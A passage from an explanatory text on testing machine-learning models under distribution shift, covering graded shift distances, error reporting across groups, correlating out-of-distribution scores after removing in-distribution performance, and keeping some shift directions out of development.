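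For each direction, the tester builds test sets at several distances, on both sides of the training data, and records the error at each. Gunasekar's grid does this for horizontal and vertical movement. It also combines the two, which shows whether shifts that are harmless separately are harmful together. Using the same examples at every position makes the comparison more precise. Distances need a unit that suits the application, such as pixels or degrees, because there is no natural way to compare a brighter image with a rotated one.

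For each direction, the report should give the error without a shift, how fast the error grows, and the distance at which it passes an acceptable limit. If the limit were 10%, classifier B would be safe at the second scanner distance but not the third. Where the data fall into groups such as hospitals or towers, the report should give the 90th percentile across groups as well as the median. It also helps to measure changes in the inputs separately from changes in the rule, as Fries and colleagues do, because more varied inputs can fix only the first kind.

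Testing every direction of shift is impossible, so testers need to know whether success in one direction predicts success in another. A plain correlation between two out-of-distribution scores is misleading because better models tend to do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts and correlates what is left. If little correlation remains, neither test can replace the other.

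Designers should keep some directions of shift out of development altogether, because once they have trained on a shift, a good score on it no longer shows that the model can handle shifts it hasn't seen, as with the test-like scenarios in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. Designers can also train on a shift by accident. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that web-scale training data cover so many styles that test sets designed to be out of distribution may no longer be. A model trained on much of the internet, for example, may do well on a test of sketches only because it has already seen many sketches.
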